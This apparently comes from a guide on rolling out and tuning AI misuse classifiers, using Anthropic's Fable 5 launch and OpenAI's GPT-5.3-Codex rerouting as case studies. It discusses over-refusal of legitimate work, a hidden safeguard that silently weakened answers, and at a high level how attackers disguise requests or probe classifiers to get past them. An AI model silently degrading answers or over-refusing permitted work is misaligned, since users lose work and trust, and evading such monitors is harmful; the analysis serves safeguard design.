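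Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so the company should keep the list short and use a stricter level for each group. It can also look for affected groups that nobody listed by checking whether the share of accounts with more than five refusals a day changes. If that share doubles while the average number of refusals barely changes, the classifier is probably refusing some people much more often, and reading their requests should show who they are.

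### A sample decision rule

As with the silent test, the company should write down its limits before the canary starts. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers first state what the safeguards must achieve, then collect evidence and decide whether it is enough. It also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or assess it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) adds that fixed thresholds let a developer explain its decisions openly.

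The rule below applies to the example service and the two-day ramp recommended earlier, which covers 1% of accounts for six hours, 5% for eighteen hours and 25% for a day. The team has a check planned at the end of each stage. "Range" means the confidence interval (the values compatible with the data), adjusted for the three checks and for repeated requests from the same user.

| Measure | Widen | Hold | Roll back |
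|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in refusals and fallbacks, 1% stage | Range entirely below 1 point | Range includes 1 point | Range entirely above 1 point |
| Rise in refusals and fallbacks, later stages | Range entirely below 0.2 points | Range includes 0.2 points | Range entirely above 0.2 points |
| Rise in refusals for each listed group, from the 5% stage | Range entirely below 5 points | Range includes 5 points | Range entirely above 5 points |
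| Classifier timeouts and crashes | Below 0.1% of requests | 0.1% to 1% | Above 1% |
| Extra delay for the slowest 5% of requests | Below 0.2 seconds | 0.2 to 1 second | Above 1 second |
| Requests blocked, compared with the silent test's prediction | At least half | Less than half | Not on this ground alone |
| Trigger requests on covered accounts | All blocked | Any gets through | Not on this ground alone |
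| Known attacks caught | At least 90% | Below 90% | Clearly fewer than the previous version caught |

The safeguard is extended to more traffic only if the results on every measure support it, and a single result in the last column triggers a rollback. The first limit on refusals is loose because six hours of data from 1% of traffic can measure the rise in refusals only to within about 0.4 percentage points. By the end of the 5% stage, the margin of error is about 0.1 points, so the limit can be tighter.

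Some tools combine all measures into one score. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, suggests starting with a pass threshold of 95 and a marginal threshold of 75, and putting critical measures in their own group. A single score suits ordinary software with many similar measures. For a safeguard, however, good response times could offset a classifier that blocks every hospital, so each measure here has its own limit.

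A company should hold a rollout when data is missing. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a paper on updating the software of robots and similar machines, describes a system that promotes a new version if the canary receives no traffic. Under that rule, a company could extend a safeguard to more traffic just because a broken connection kept it from receiving any. The paper's system also at first counted cases awaiting a human decision as violations, so a canary could appear to fail only because nobody had reviewed those cases yet. To avoid the same problem, a company should leave ungraded flags out of its count of false positives until somebody has read them.

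A hold delays protection for everyone outside the canary, so a named person should have to decide within 24 hours whether to widen or roll back. The known-attacks limit needs the most judgement. A new classifier that catches 70% of attacks and refuses few harmless requests is better than none, so it can be sensible to widen it while engineers improve it. An update that catches fewer attacks than the version it replaces should be rolled back. A severe fault should trigger an immediate rollback, even between planned checks.

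The numbers in the table are starting points. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have given little formal attention to applying canary methods to model releases when the data keep changing, and treats the comparison length and rollback margin as settings to test by experiment. Meta's engineers can replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before using it. KL and colleagues report that this and other improvements cut the share of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% over a year. The example service could do the same with the records from its silent test. It would repeatedly draw two random groups of accounts, both without the classifier in blocking mode, and apply the refusal limits to each pair. If the limits triggered a rollback in more than 5% of pairs, they would be too strict or the samples too small.

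## Releasing a model while its safeguards are still too broad

If a classifier blocks too many harmless requests on a model already in use, the company can pause the classifier's rollout while engineers improve it. The decision is harder for a new model, because the release may be acceptable only with the classifier, and making the classifier precise can take months after the model is ready. The company can wait, release the model only to vetted users, or release it to everyone with an overly broad classifier and narrow the classifier later. Anthropic did all three in 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, released Claude Fable 5 to the public with deliberately broad classifiers in June, and by the end of November had paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers improved.

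### What each choice costs

Delaying the release keeps the new model away from attackers until the company has safeguards that can stop them. Fixing the classifier after release can't take back weapon instructions that someone has already obtained. The delay also gives testers time to attack a version that is no longer changing. But it means that even novelists and accountants go without the better model because the company can't yet distinguish vaccine researchers from people who want to make poison.

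Releasing a model only to vetted users makes sense when defenders can use its abilities first. If a model is very good at finding holes in software, the maintainers of widely used programs can close those holes before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyberdefenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. However, the company has to choose who benefits. The protection also depends on how well it controls access, and contractors got hold of Mythos Preview despite the restrictions.

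The case for a wide release with a broad safeguard depends on the fallback. If the classifier redirects a student's question about cell division to the previous model, she gets the same answer she would have got if the company had waited. Everyone with questions on other subjects gets the new model weeks earlier. On the example service, a classifier that redirected 5% of requests would leave the new model answering 9.5 million a day. The argument is weaker for API customers who haven't set up a fallback.

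A fallback doesn't help with harmful requests that the classifier misses. If the broad classifier missed 5% of the example service's 100 daily harmful requests, the new model would answer five a day, or 280 over eight weeks. That might be tolerable if the new model were only slightly more useful to an attacker than the old one, but not if it could help a novice make a weapon. The decision to release early should therefore depend mainly on these misses, even though most complaints will be about false positives.

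### One model in two forms

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a new set of classifiers. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient to release such a model publicly.

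Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and users saw a notice whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead. (A further safeguard, on requests about building advanced AI, gave no notice until Anthropic apologised and made it visible, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive work in general, not just writing exploits, because the model could also carry out other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It now redirected most biology and chemistry requests, because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic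 changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Gene therapies use such viruses to deliver treatment, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less common.

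Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, but demanding work seems to have triggered the classifiers more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate gives every task equal weight, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The drop is so large that blocked questions were probably counted as wrong, since Opus 4.8 would have answered many of them correctly.

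The evidence that the safeguards caught harmful requests was fairly good for a launch. Testers in Anthropic's reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic wrote that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

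The safeguards were also built in a rush. Anthropic doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. Later in June it suspended the model after someone bypassed the safeguards, and the model returned with a hacking classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often than before.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's biology classifier to block some requests that were almost certainly harmless. It calls these requests the *safety margin*. Biology requests can be arranged on a line from the most innocent to the most dangerous. The classifier's boundary falls somewhere on this line, and it redirects every request on the dangerous side. Anthropic divides the line into four bands, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

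| Band | Example | June launch | After the August update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Suggest a title for a school poster about cells | Allowed | Allowed |
| Very likely harmless | Explain a blood test result | Redirected | Mostly allowed |
| Dual-use, meaning useful for medicine or for harm | Alter a virus's shell so that it reaches liver cells | Redirected | Redirected |
| Clearly harmful | Make a virus deadlier | Redirected | Redirected |

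With a perfect classifier, the boundary would lie between the blood test and the virus shell. Real classifiers misjudge some requests, and attackers try to make dangerous ones look ordinary. Suppose a classifier scores danger from 0 to 100, and the company wants to stop every request that should score 60 or more. If a good disguise can lower a score by 30 points, a request that should score 60 may score only 30. To catch it, the company must block everything that scores 30 or more, including a safety margin of harmless requests that score between 30 and 60.

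The company can shrink the margin by raising the threshold from 30 to 50, but then disguised requests that score between 30 and 50 get through. If it first retrains the classifier until a disguise lowers a score by at most 10 points, a request that deserves 60 will still score at least 50, so the higher threshold will stop as much as the lower one did. Harmless users would notice much the same improvement either way, so only a test with disguised attacks can show whether the company has improved the classifier or only raised the threshold.

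A margin also protects only against disguised requests that still score above the lower threshold. If a jailbreak reduces the score of a weapon request to 5, the request will pass at either threshold, so the lower one would block more ordinary biology questions without stopping it.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier on August 7, 59 days after the launch. Staff had first rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then created new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research requests. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Requests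 that still triggered a fallback went to Opus 5, a newer model than the one used in June.

Those who gained most were people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand symptoms, students, and health workers with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company illustrated the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a classifier might reasonably mistake such work for an attempt to make a poison.

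An 85% drop in biology fallbacks could leave researchers no better off. If 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks came from everyday health and school questions, and the update removed exactly those, a virologist would see as many as before. Anthropic has described the figure in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if such requests caused nearly all the fallbacks, but the later description is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what changed.

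The August announcement gave no miss rate for either version of the classifier. This omission is serious because a drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether misses rose. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 fallbacks were real attempts at misuse. One update might release 850 harmless requests, and another 845 harmless requests and five of the misuse attempts. Both would cut fallbacks by 85%, but the second would let through half of the misuse that the old classifier caught.

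Anthropic could have largely settled the matter by running both versions on the same few hundred disguised attacks and publishing the percentage each one caught. Attackers would learn little from those two numbers, and the company has published comparable figures for its research classifiers.

Anthropic did not wait for better safeguards because it estimated that doing so would delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. The 59 days support that estimate. But people were already asking older Claude models about symptoms and lab results. Silently testing the broad classifier on that traffic could have revealed the most common false positives before the launch, and perhaps let Anthropic start with a narrower classifier without much delay.

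### The people who lost access

A broad safeguard most harms people whose work resembles what it is meant to stop. In techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer complained that the older model offered instead was also restricted, and eventually used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), to prove the flaw existed and fix it.

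The engineer's main argument is that criminals can switch models too. This is a good objection to blocking work that a freely available model already does well, since the safeguard delays an attacker little longer than it takes to change models. It is much less persuasive for abilities that only the most advanced models have, because an attacker has no equally good substitute. A precise classifier could allow the one-line fix and still block the advanced attack, but a broad one blocks both, and the defender has more to lose from the delay.

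Fallbacks also disrupt work in ways that a count of flagged requests would miss. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a scientist could trigger one by uploading a paper. The conversation then stays on an Opus model until she switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again. If the flag comes at the third of her 30 messages and she doesn't switch back, the weaker model answers 28 of them.

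To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifier blocks before any output. It justifies this by saying that, as of September 2026, biology is among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. Even if that is true, a scientist whose request is wrongly flagged pays for that request and then pays separately for the answer from Opus.

Anthropic mainly serves these users through verification. Its Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security professionals models with fewer blocks, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists. Both programmes took time to extend to Anthropic's best models. At the June launch, Penn told Axios there was no clear timeline for a broader programme. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first life scientists, in partnership with the US government. But Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version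 of Fable 5.1, was still available only to a set of US organisations.

*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, which Anthropic published on October 6, 2026, opened applications for Mythos 5.1 to security teams, with three tiers of access for different kinds of work. Anthropic also acknowledged that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Security teams outside Project Glasswing had been waiting since June, almost four months, for a regular way to apply for a model of this kind.

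Verification has its own drawbacks, which techtipsy lists as several business days of waiting, a copy of an ID or passport, the loss of any exemption from data retention, and the chance of refusal. A bank's security team can probably manage all this. An engineer who spends an hour a month on security probably won't bother, and a company with strict data rules may be unable to apply. The programmes therefore help specialists more than the many people who do a little security work as part of another job, and those people still need a more precise classifier.

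*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, still called it reasonable to give the full model to a few and a guarded version to everyone while security teams prepared for AI-assisted attacks. According to Axios, OpenAI also gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities.

### From narrower safeguards to a pause

Fable 5.1 came with a narrower hacking classifier. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. The same announcement describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is too generous because part of the drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search software for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not. Another part may only have reversed the extra strictness that followed the June suspension. Requests for penetration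 testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to Opus models.

Anthropic started with a narrow safeguard against distillation and planned to broaden it. Some distillers had extracted Claude's private reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation through the API while keeping the record of its thinking. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it blocked this method for new API accounts but left it available to existing accounts until future models. The delay gave customers time to adjust their software, but it also let distillers who already had accounts keep using the method. These operations often use thousands of fake accounts.

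On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, again as a guarded public model alongside a less restricted Mythos version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Five months after the first launch, Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warned that many biology and security queries would go to less capable models. Anthropic had kept its promise to narrow the safeguards for everyday health questions and for finding vulnerabilities, but professional biologists and penetration testers still needed verification.

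Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on safeguards. Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

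Most of the headlines about the essay covered a different delay, which is easy to confuse with this pause. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. That delay affects a model Anthropic has yet to train, whereas the pause on general release holds back launches until the classifiers are ready. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that current models stayed on sale during the pretraining delay.

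In August, Anthropic defended the early release of Fable 5 by saying that waiting would have delayed it by weeks or months. In November it accepted a similar delay for its new models. It could have released them with an even wider safety margin instead, and the quoted passage doesn't explain why it didn't. Perhaps the classifiers missed too many disguised attacks, which a wider margin may not fix. Or perhaps more subjects become dangerous as models improve, and a margin wide enough to cover them would block too much of what customers want. Amodei's wording fits the first explanation better, since he wrote about misuse and what more capable models require, not about frustrated users.

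Under either explanation, a company should release first and narrow the safeguard later only if the broad safeguard already withstands people who try to get past it and doesn't affect most users. Fable 5's safeguard didn't affect most users, but within weeks of the launch, the June bypass cast doubt on its resistance to attack. A company that can't show such resistance should wait or limit the model to vetted users, however good its plans for reducing false positives.

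Waiting may also be less expensive than companies fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially since investors were reacting to the whole announcement. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

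More staff should help, but the quoted passage doesn't give a test that the classifiers must pass before releases resume. Anthropic could publish one, such as a minimum number of hours that experts must need to find a universal jailbreak and a maximum share of known attacks that the classifiers may miss. Otherwise, when the next model comes out, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether Anthropic improved the classifiers or lowered its standard.

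## When the safeguard itself causes harm

Anthropic expected Fable 5's first biology classifier to redirect harmless questions, and accepted this to release the model sooner. Safeguards also cause unplanned harm. Engineers call a change that breaks a working feature a *regression*. A regression in a safeguard might stop a programmer from uploading her own code, or give her answers from an older model than the one she chose. Users complain about some of these faults within the hour, but others leave so few traces that users blame the model or themselves.

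### How safeguards go wrong

Wrong flags are the easiest fault to notice, and a small change can cause many of them. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a reviewer called Guardian, a second AI agent that checks proposed actions against written instructions. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that after an update changed those instructions on July 9, Guardian began to flag ordinary uploads of code to programmers' own private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions on July 13. In a company's data, this fault appears as a jump in flags right after a release, concentrated on one or two routine actions. Users also find that something they did the day before no longer works.

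Wrong routing is harder to see because everyone still gets an answer. The classifier may have flagged a harmless request, or the router, the program that picks a model, may have diverted a request that wasn't flagged. Comparing the number of flags with the number of fallbacks shows which happened. If the example service's classifier raises its usual 5,000 flags a day but the older model answers 200,000 requests, the fault is in the router. If both numbers rise together, the classifier is more likely the cause. Refusals may not rise in either case, and users may first notice that answers are slower or feel different.

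A safeguard can also change the answer, for example by adding instructions that make the model vaguer. The log then shows the usual model, no refusal and a normal response time. Unless the safeguard records each intervention, the only signs are lower ratings and more failed tasks. A user who gets a poor answer this way will probably assume the model is bad at the subject.

Extra checks add delay and expense even when they let the request through. Two more seconds hardly matter in a chat, but a programming agent that makes 200 requests one after another would take nearly seven minutes longer to finish. If the check affects only 1% of requests, the service's average delay rises by 0.02 seconds, so engineers need to look at the slowest requests and at whole tasks. The checks also raise spending per finished task, which customers may not notice until they get the bill.

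In long conversations, one mistake can recur with every message, because the model rereads the earlier messages and files each time. With Fable, the trigger may be text the user has never seen, since Anthropic also checks the app's memory and material from connected services. Suppose a programmer uploads a server log with the third of 30 messages, and switches back to Fable after every fallback. One misjudged file could then produce 28 flags. A hundred such conversations a day would add 2,800 flags on the example service, more than half its usual daily total. When this happens, flags per affected conversation rise while the number of affected conversations stays about the same. The programmer sees the classifier block a question about button colours, and may find that the same question works in a new chat. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before retrying, but this is unlikely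 to help if the trigger came from a search result.

Some safeguards affect a whole account. According to an OpenAI help page, if an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, extra checks may run on everything it sends to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. New flags can extend the period. OpenAI planned to apply these checks across both Codex and ChatGPT, so a programmer wrongly flagged in Codex for working on a login page might later wait longer when asking ChatGPT for a recipe.

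### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wrong model

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable at hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no definitive proof the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out. The model was the first that OpenAI launched with the safeguards it reserves for that level of hacking ability.

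A fast classifier first decided whether a conversation was about computer security. If so, a second model assessed how dangerous the content was, separating ordinary security work from advanced attack techniques and plainly harmful actions. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to count strikes against accounts. The less capable model was GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

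Rerouting is milder than refusing because a wrongly flagged developer still gets help from a good model. It also keeps attackers from using the best one. But developers notice a refusal immediately, whereas they can't tell right away that an answer came from GPT-5.2 unless the product displays a notice.

OpenAI knew the second model would make many mistakes on difficult cases. It tested the monitor on past jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and on requests near the boundary between low and high risk. Security experts supplied the correct labels.

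| Content checked | Share of high-risk content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Nearly two in three flagged prompts in this test, and about three in four flagged answers, were not high-risk. The test used deliberately hard examples, so these figures don't give the error rate on live traffic. OpenAI wrote that it had prioritized catching dangerous content and that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use by accident. It couldn't easily reduce these mistakes by loosening the monitor, because the monitor already missed more than a fifth of the high-risk prompts. Hired testers also found six universal jailbreaks in an earlier setup of the monitor.

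The public warning was milder. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on launch day, said that developers doing security-related work might notice the safeguards while the company calibrated them. It offered identity checks to people who needed the model for riskier security work. Someone building an ordinary website had no reason to think the warning applied to them.

A week later, some users got the older model without asking for it. In *Ask HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying subscriber says Codex worked normally on the morning of February 12 but was much slower and felt very different that afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response. A bug had apparently been wrongly flagging people for hacking.

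Most users don't read logs, and those who didn't notice the change of model would have had trouble explaining their results. A programmer might have rewritten a clear request several times, or abandoned a plan because GPT-5.3-Codex seemed to have failed at it. Teams comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2 that week could have unknowingly compared GPT-5.2 with itself.

Users on OpenAI's forum shared a company notice about the rerouting. In the notice, as quoted in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI told affected users to verify their identity to get the model back and said it planned to add notifications to all its Codex products. The rerouting was therefore running before OpenAI could notify users in every product. The notifications should have come first. A notification needs only a line of text and the name of the model that answered, and it would have shown what was going wrong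 on the first afternoon.

Identity checks were also a poor remedy for the bug. They make sense for a security researcher who wants to do risky work, but OpenAI was asking wrongly flagged web developers for identification because of its own mistake. OpenAI appears to have fixed the bug soon afterwards without requiring anything from those affected. A later comment in the Hacker News thread says the rerouting had returned for someone who had already verified, so verification didn't reliably prevent it.

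OpenAI doesn't say in its system card, help page or developer documentation how many people the bug affected or for how long. It should be able to work this out by counting the requests for GPT-5.3-Codex that GPT-5.2 answered each hour. If it published the times, even teams that never complained could see whether to repeat that day's work. Emailing each affected account would be better still.

By the end of April, Codex had a banner telling users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and that responses might take longer. The quoted wording doesn't mention a weaker model, although Vaughan reports that the product also showed a rerouting notice and that the logs named the model. People were still reporting flags on harmless work, including rearranging an app's screens and preparing an entry for a machine learning competition.

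For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the banner with a message that the request needs extra safety checks, which can take time. If the response passes, it continues on the same model; otherwise, the user is told that OpenAI can't show the content. While waiting, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control won't silently switch models. According to the help page, a notice alone doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation. Vaughan still described automatic downgrades to GPT-5.2 in July, so the change may not have reached every model and product at once.

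The new design makes people wait instead of giving them a weaker answer without their agreement. For most work this is better, because users can see a delay and decide what to do about it. A developer whose whole account is under extra checks might disagree, because the delays add up over a day.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Fable 5's hacking and biology classifiers notified users when they acted, but its safeguard on requests about building advanced AI models did not at first. Anthropic disclosed that safeguard in the model's 319-page system card.

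Reports differ on what happened to those requests. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a silent switch to a less capable model. The system card, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), says Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" for requests aimed at frontier AI development. Users might notice a switch of model from the speed or style of an answer, but weakened answers from the same model would be much harder to spot.

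In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release it quickly "with very few false positives".

The argument for hiding fallback notices has some force. Suppose a chip designer working for a hostile government asks for help with an AI processor and sees a fallback notice. He can reword the question until the notice disappears, and after twenty attempts he knows roughly which requests trigger it. To stop him, the classifier must also catch the reworded questions, which look more like ordinary engineering questions, so it will flag more ordinary engineers. If he never sees a notice, he doesn't know which wording worked, and the classifier can target a narrower set of requests.

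Secrecy works poorly in a field where people can test the answers. Chip designers and AI engineers measure how fast their code runs, so a well-funded team that had read the system card could compare Fable's work with another model's and discard whatever was slow. The checking would delay them, which has some value. But a graduate student without a second model or spare processors would be more likely to trust the bad answer and build on it, so the people most easily misled would often be those Anthropic did not want to stop.

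Hiding the safeguard also prevents users from reporting false positives, because they don't know when one has occurred. Anthropic may have been right that there were very few, but if it was wrong, it couldn't find out from user complaints. People who know that a model sometimes weakens its answers also have reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including the great majority that no safeguard affected.

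AI researchers objected as soon as they found the passage, and some also objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. That would at least bind the company that gains most from the restriction.

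Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 10, the day after the release. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised.

Anthropic kept the restriction. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms forbid using the model to create competing AI systems, and that it didn't want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. It added that most coding and machine learning work was unaffected. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals altogether would be much better.

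According to Anthropic, a visible safeguard has to cover more ground and so catches more harmless requests. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that false positives would rise and that the company gave no timeline for reducing them. Anthropic's statement contains no false positive figures for either version. By September, the company listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It is hard to tell how reassuring this is without numbers, because the only category left for comparison is hacking, where Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates.

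The extra false positives were still worth accepting. An engineer who sees a wrong fallback can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, but can do none of these if the fallback is hidden. Anthropic's original choice of secrecy also looks weaker when compared with its other safeguards. The company had made the hacking and biology classifiers visible from the start, even though mistakes there could kill people, and used secrecy where the main benefit was a quicker launch.

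To keep attackers from probing a check, a company could have it record requests without changing the answers. Staff could then investigate accounts that repeatedly ask for forbidden help, and close them if necessary. The first few answers would get through, which rules this out for requests about weapons that could kill thousands. The tradeoff seems reasonable for chip design, where a rival needs sustained help over months.

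### Telling users and their software

When Fable falls back to another model in one of Anthropic's apps, the app now labels the response with that model's name. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation until they either edit the request or send it to a less capable model. This suits people who are comparing models or would rather wait than get a weaker answer.

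A label helps only if somebody reads it. An agent working overnight may use 40 answers from the fallback model before its owner wakes up, and a paragraph copied into a report loses its label. Systems should therefore store the model's name with the work as well as show it on the screen. Vaughan notes that Codex's session files record the change of model, which matters to companies that must document how they produced their software.

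Customers' programs need the reason a request was blocked in a form they can process. When a Fable request sent through the API is blocked and no fallback is configured, Anthropic returns the code 200, which normally means success, along with a field giving the reason the model stopped. The code is technically accurate, since the server and the classifier both worked. But a program that checks only for error codes could treat the blocked request as finished and save an empty answer.

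OpenAI returns an error when it blocks a suspicious request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, gives the code as `cyber_policy`. The error helps customers notice the block, but it can arrive partway through an answer, after the customer's app has displayed the first half. For customers with no-retention agreements, the page describes the same code for a single suspicious request and for the temporary loss of access after repeated ones, though the two need different responses. A program might skip one blocked request and carry on, but if the organisation has lost access, retrying won't help and somebody needs to contact support.

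Separate error codes would let users tell a blocked request from lost access. The error for a blocked request should also include the broad subject and, in a long conversation, the message or file that triggered the block. A programmer who learned that her server log was the trigger could remove it and continue.

Telling her which line of the file triggered the classifier, and what it scored, would help her even more, but attackers would get the same information and could edit their requests until the score fell. Naming the file seems a fair compromise for ordinary accounts, and vetted users could see more.

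### Appeals and account limits

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the user knows what to dispute. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber says the warning didn't contain enough information to identify the activity behind it, and asks which request caused the warning, which policy it broke, and whether a manual review could remove the warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the warning was wrong, but the questions are reasonable either way, and the email should have answered the first two.

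OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button for reporting a bad answer or check, which helps improve the system but doesn't immediately lift checks on the account. People whose permitted work is repeatedly blocked can write to support with the exact message, the time, the model and a short description of the task. These details are sensible to ask for because they let staff find the request in the logs, but the user ends up doing most of the investigating.

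How quickly a company answers an appeal matters more than the form the appeal takes. According to OpenAI's developer page, customers under a seven-day limit on API access should contact support if they need it back sooner. If support takes five days to agree that the limit was a mistake, the appeal shortens it by only two days. For temporary limits, a company should aim to answer within hours, or restore access while it reviews the case unless the suspected misuse is severe.

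Limits can also affect people who did nothing wrong. If a business doesn't tell OpenAI which of its users sent each request, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user's activity. For example, a tutoring company might have 2,000 students, one of whom keeps asking for working attack code. If the company sends a separate identifier for each student, OpenAI may cut off only that student, after warnings and a review by a person. Without identifiers, all 2,000 could lose their tutor for a week. Adding identifiers is little work compared with that disruption, and an identifier can be a random code instead of a name.

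Verification, the other remedy for a false flag, can fail for the same reason as the original request. Vaughan cites a subscriber's complaint that false flags had also blocked the verification process. A support route shouldn't depend on the system whose mistakes it exists to correct. False flags also take up reviewers' time. OpenAI's system card warns that they can delay the discovery of real attackers, and they could also slow appeals if the same staff review both flags and appeals.

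### Who pays for a blocked request

Users who get no answer will expect not to pay for one. Anthropic charges for requests blocked by some of Fable's classifiers but not for those blocked by others.

| What happens to the request | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|
| The hacking classifier blocks it before any output | Nothing |
| The biology, distillation or AI development classifier blocks it before any output | The blocked request |
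| Any classifier stops it partway through the answer | The input, and the output up to that point |
| An Opus model answers instead | The Opus answer, in addition to any charge above |

Switching models in the middle of a long conversation adds another cost. The service normally caches its processing of the earlier text so it doesn't have to repeat the work for every message. A fallback model can't use Fable's cache, so it has to process everything again. Anthropic gives customers a credit for this, which is fair because they didn't ask for the switch.

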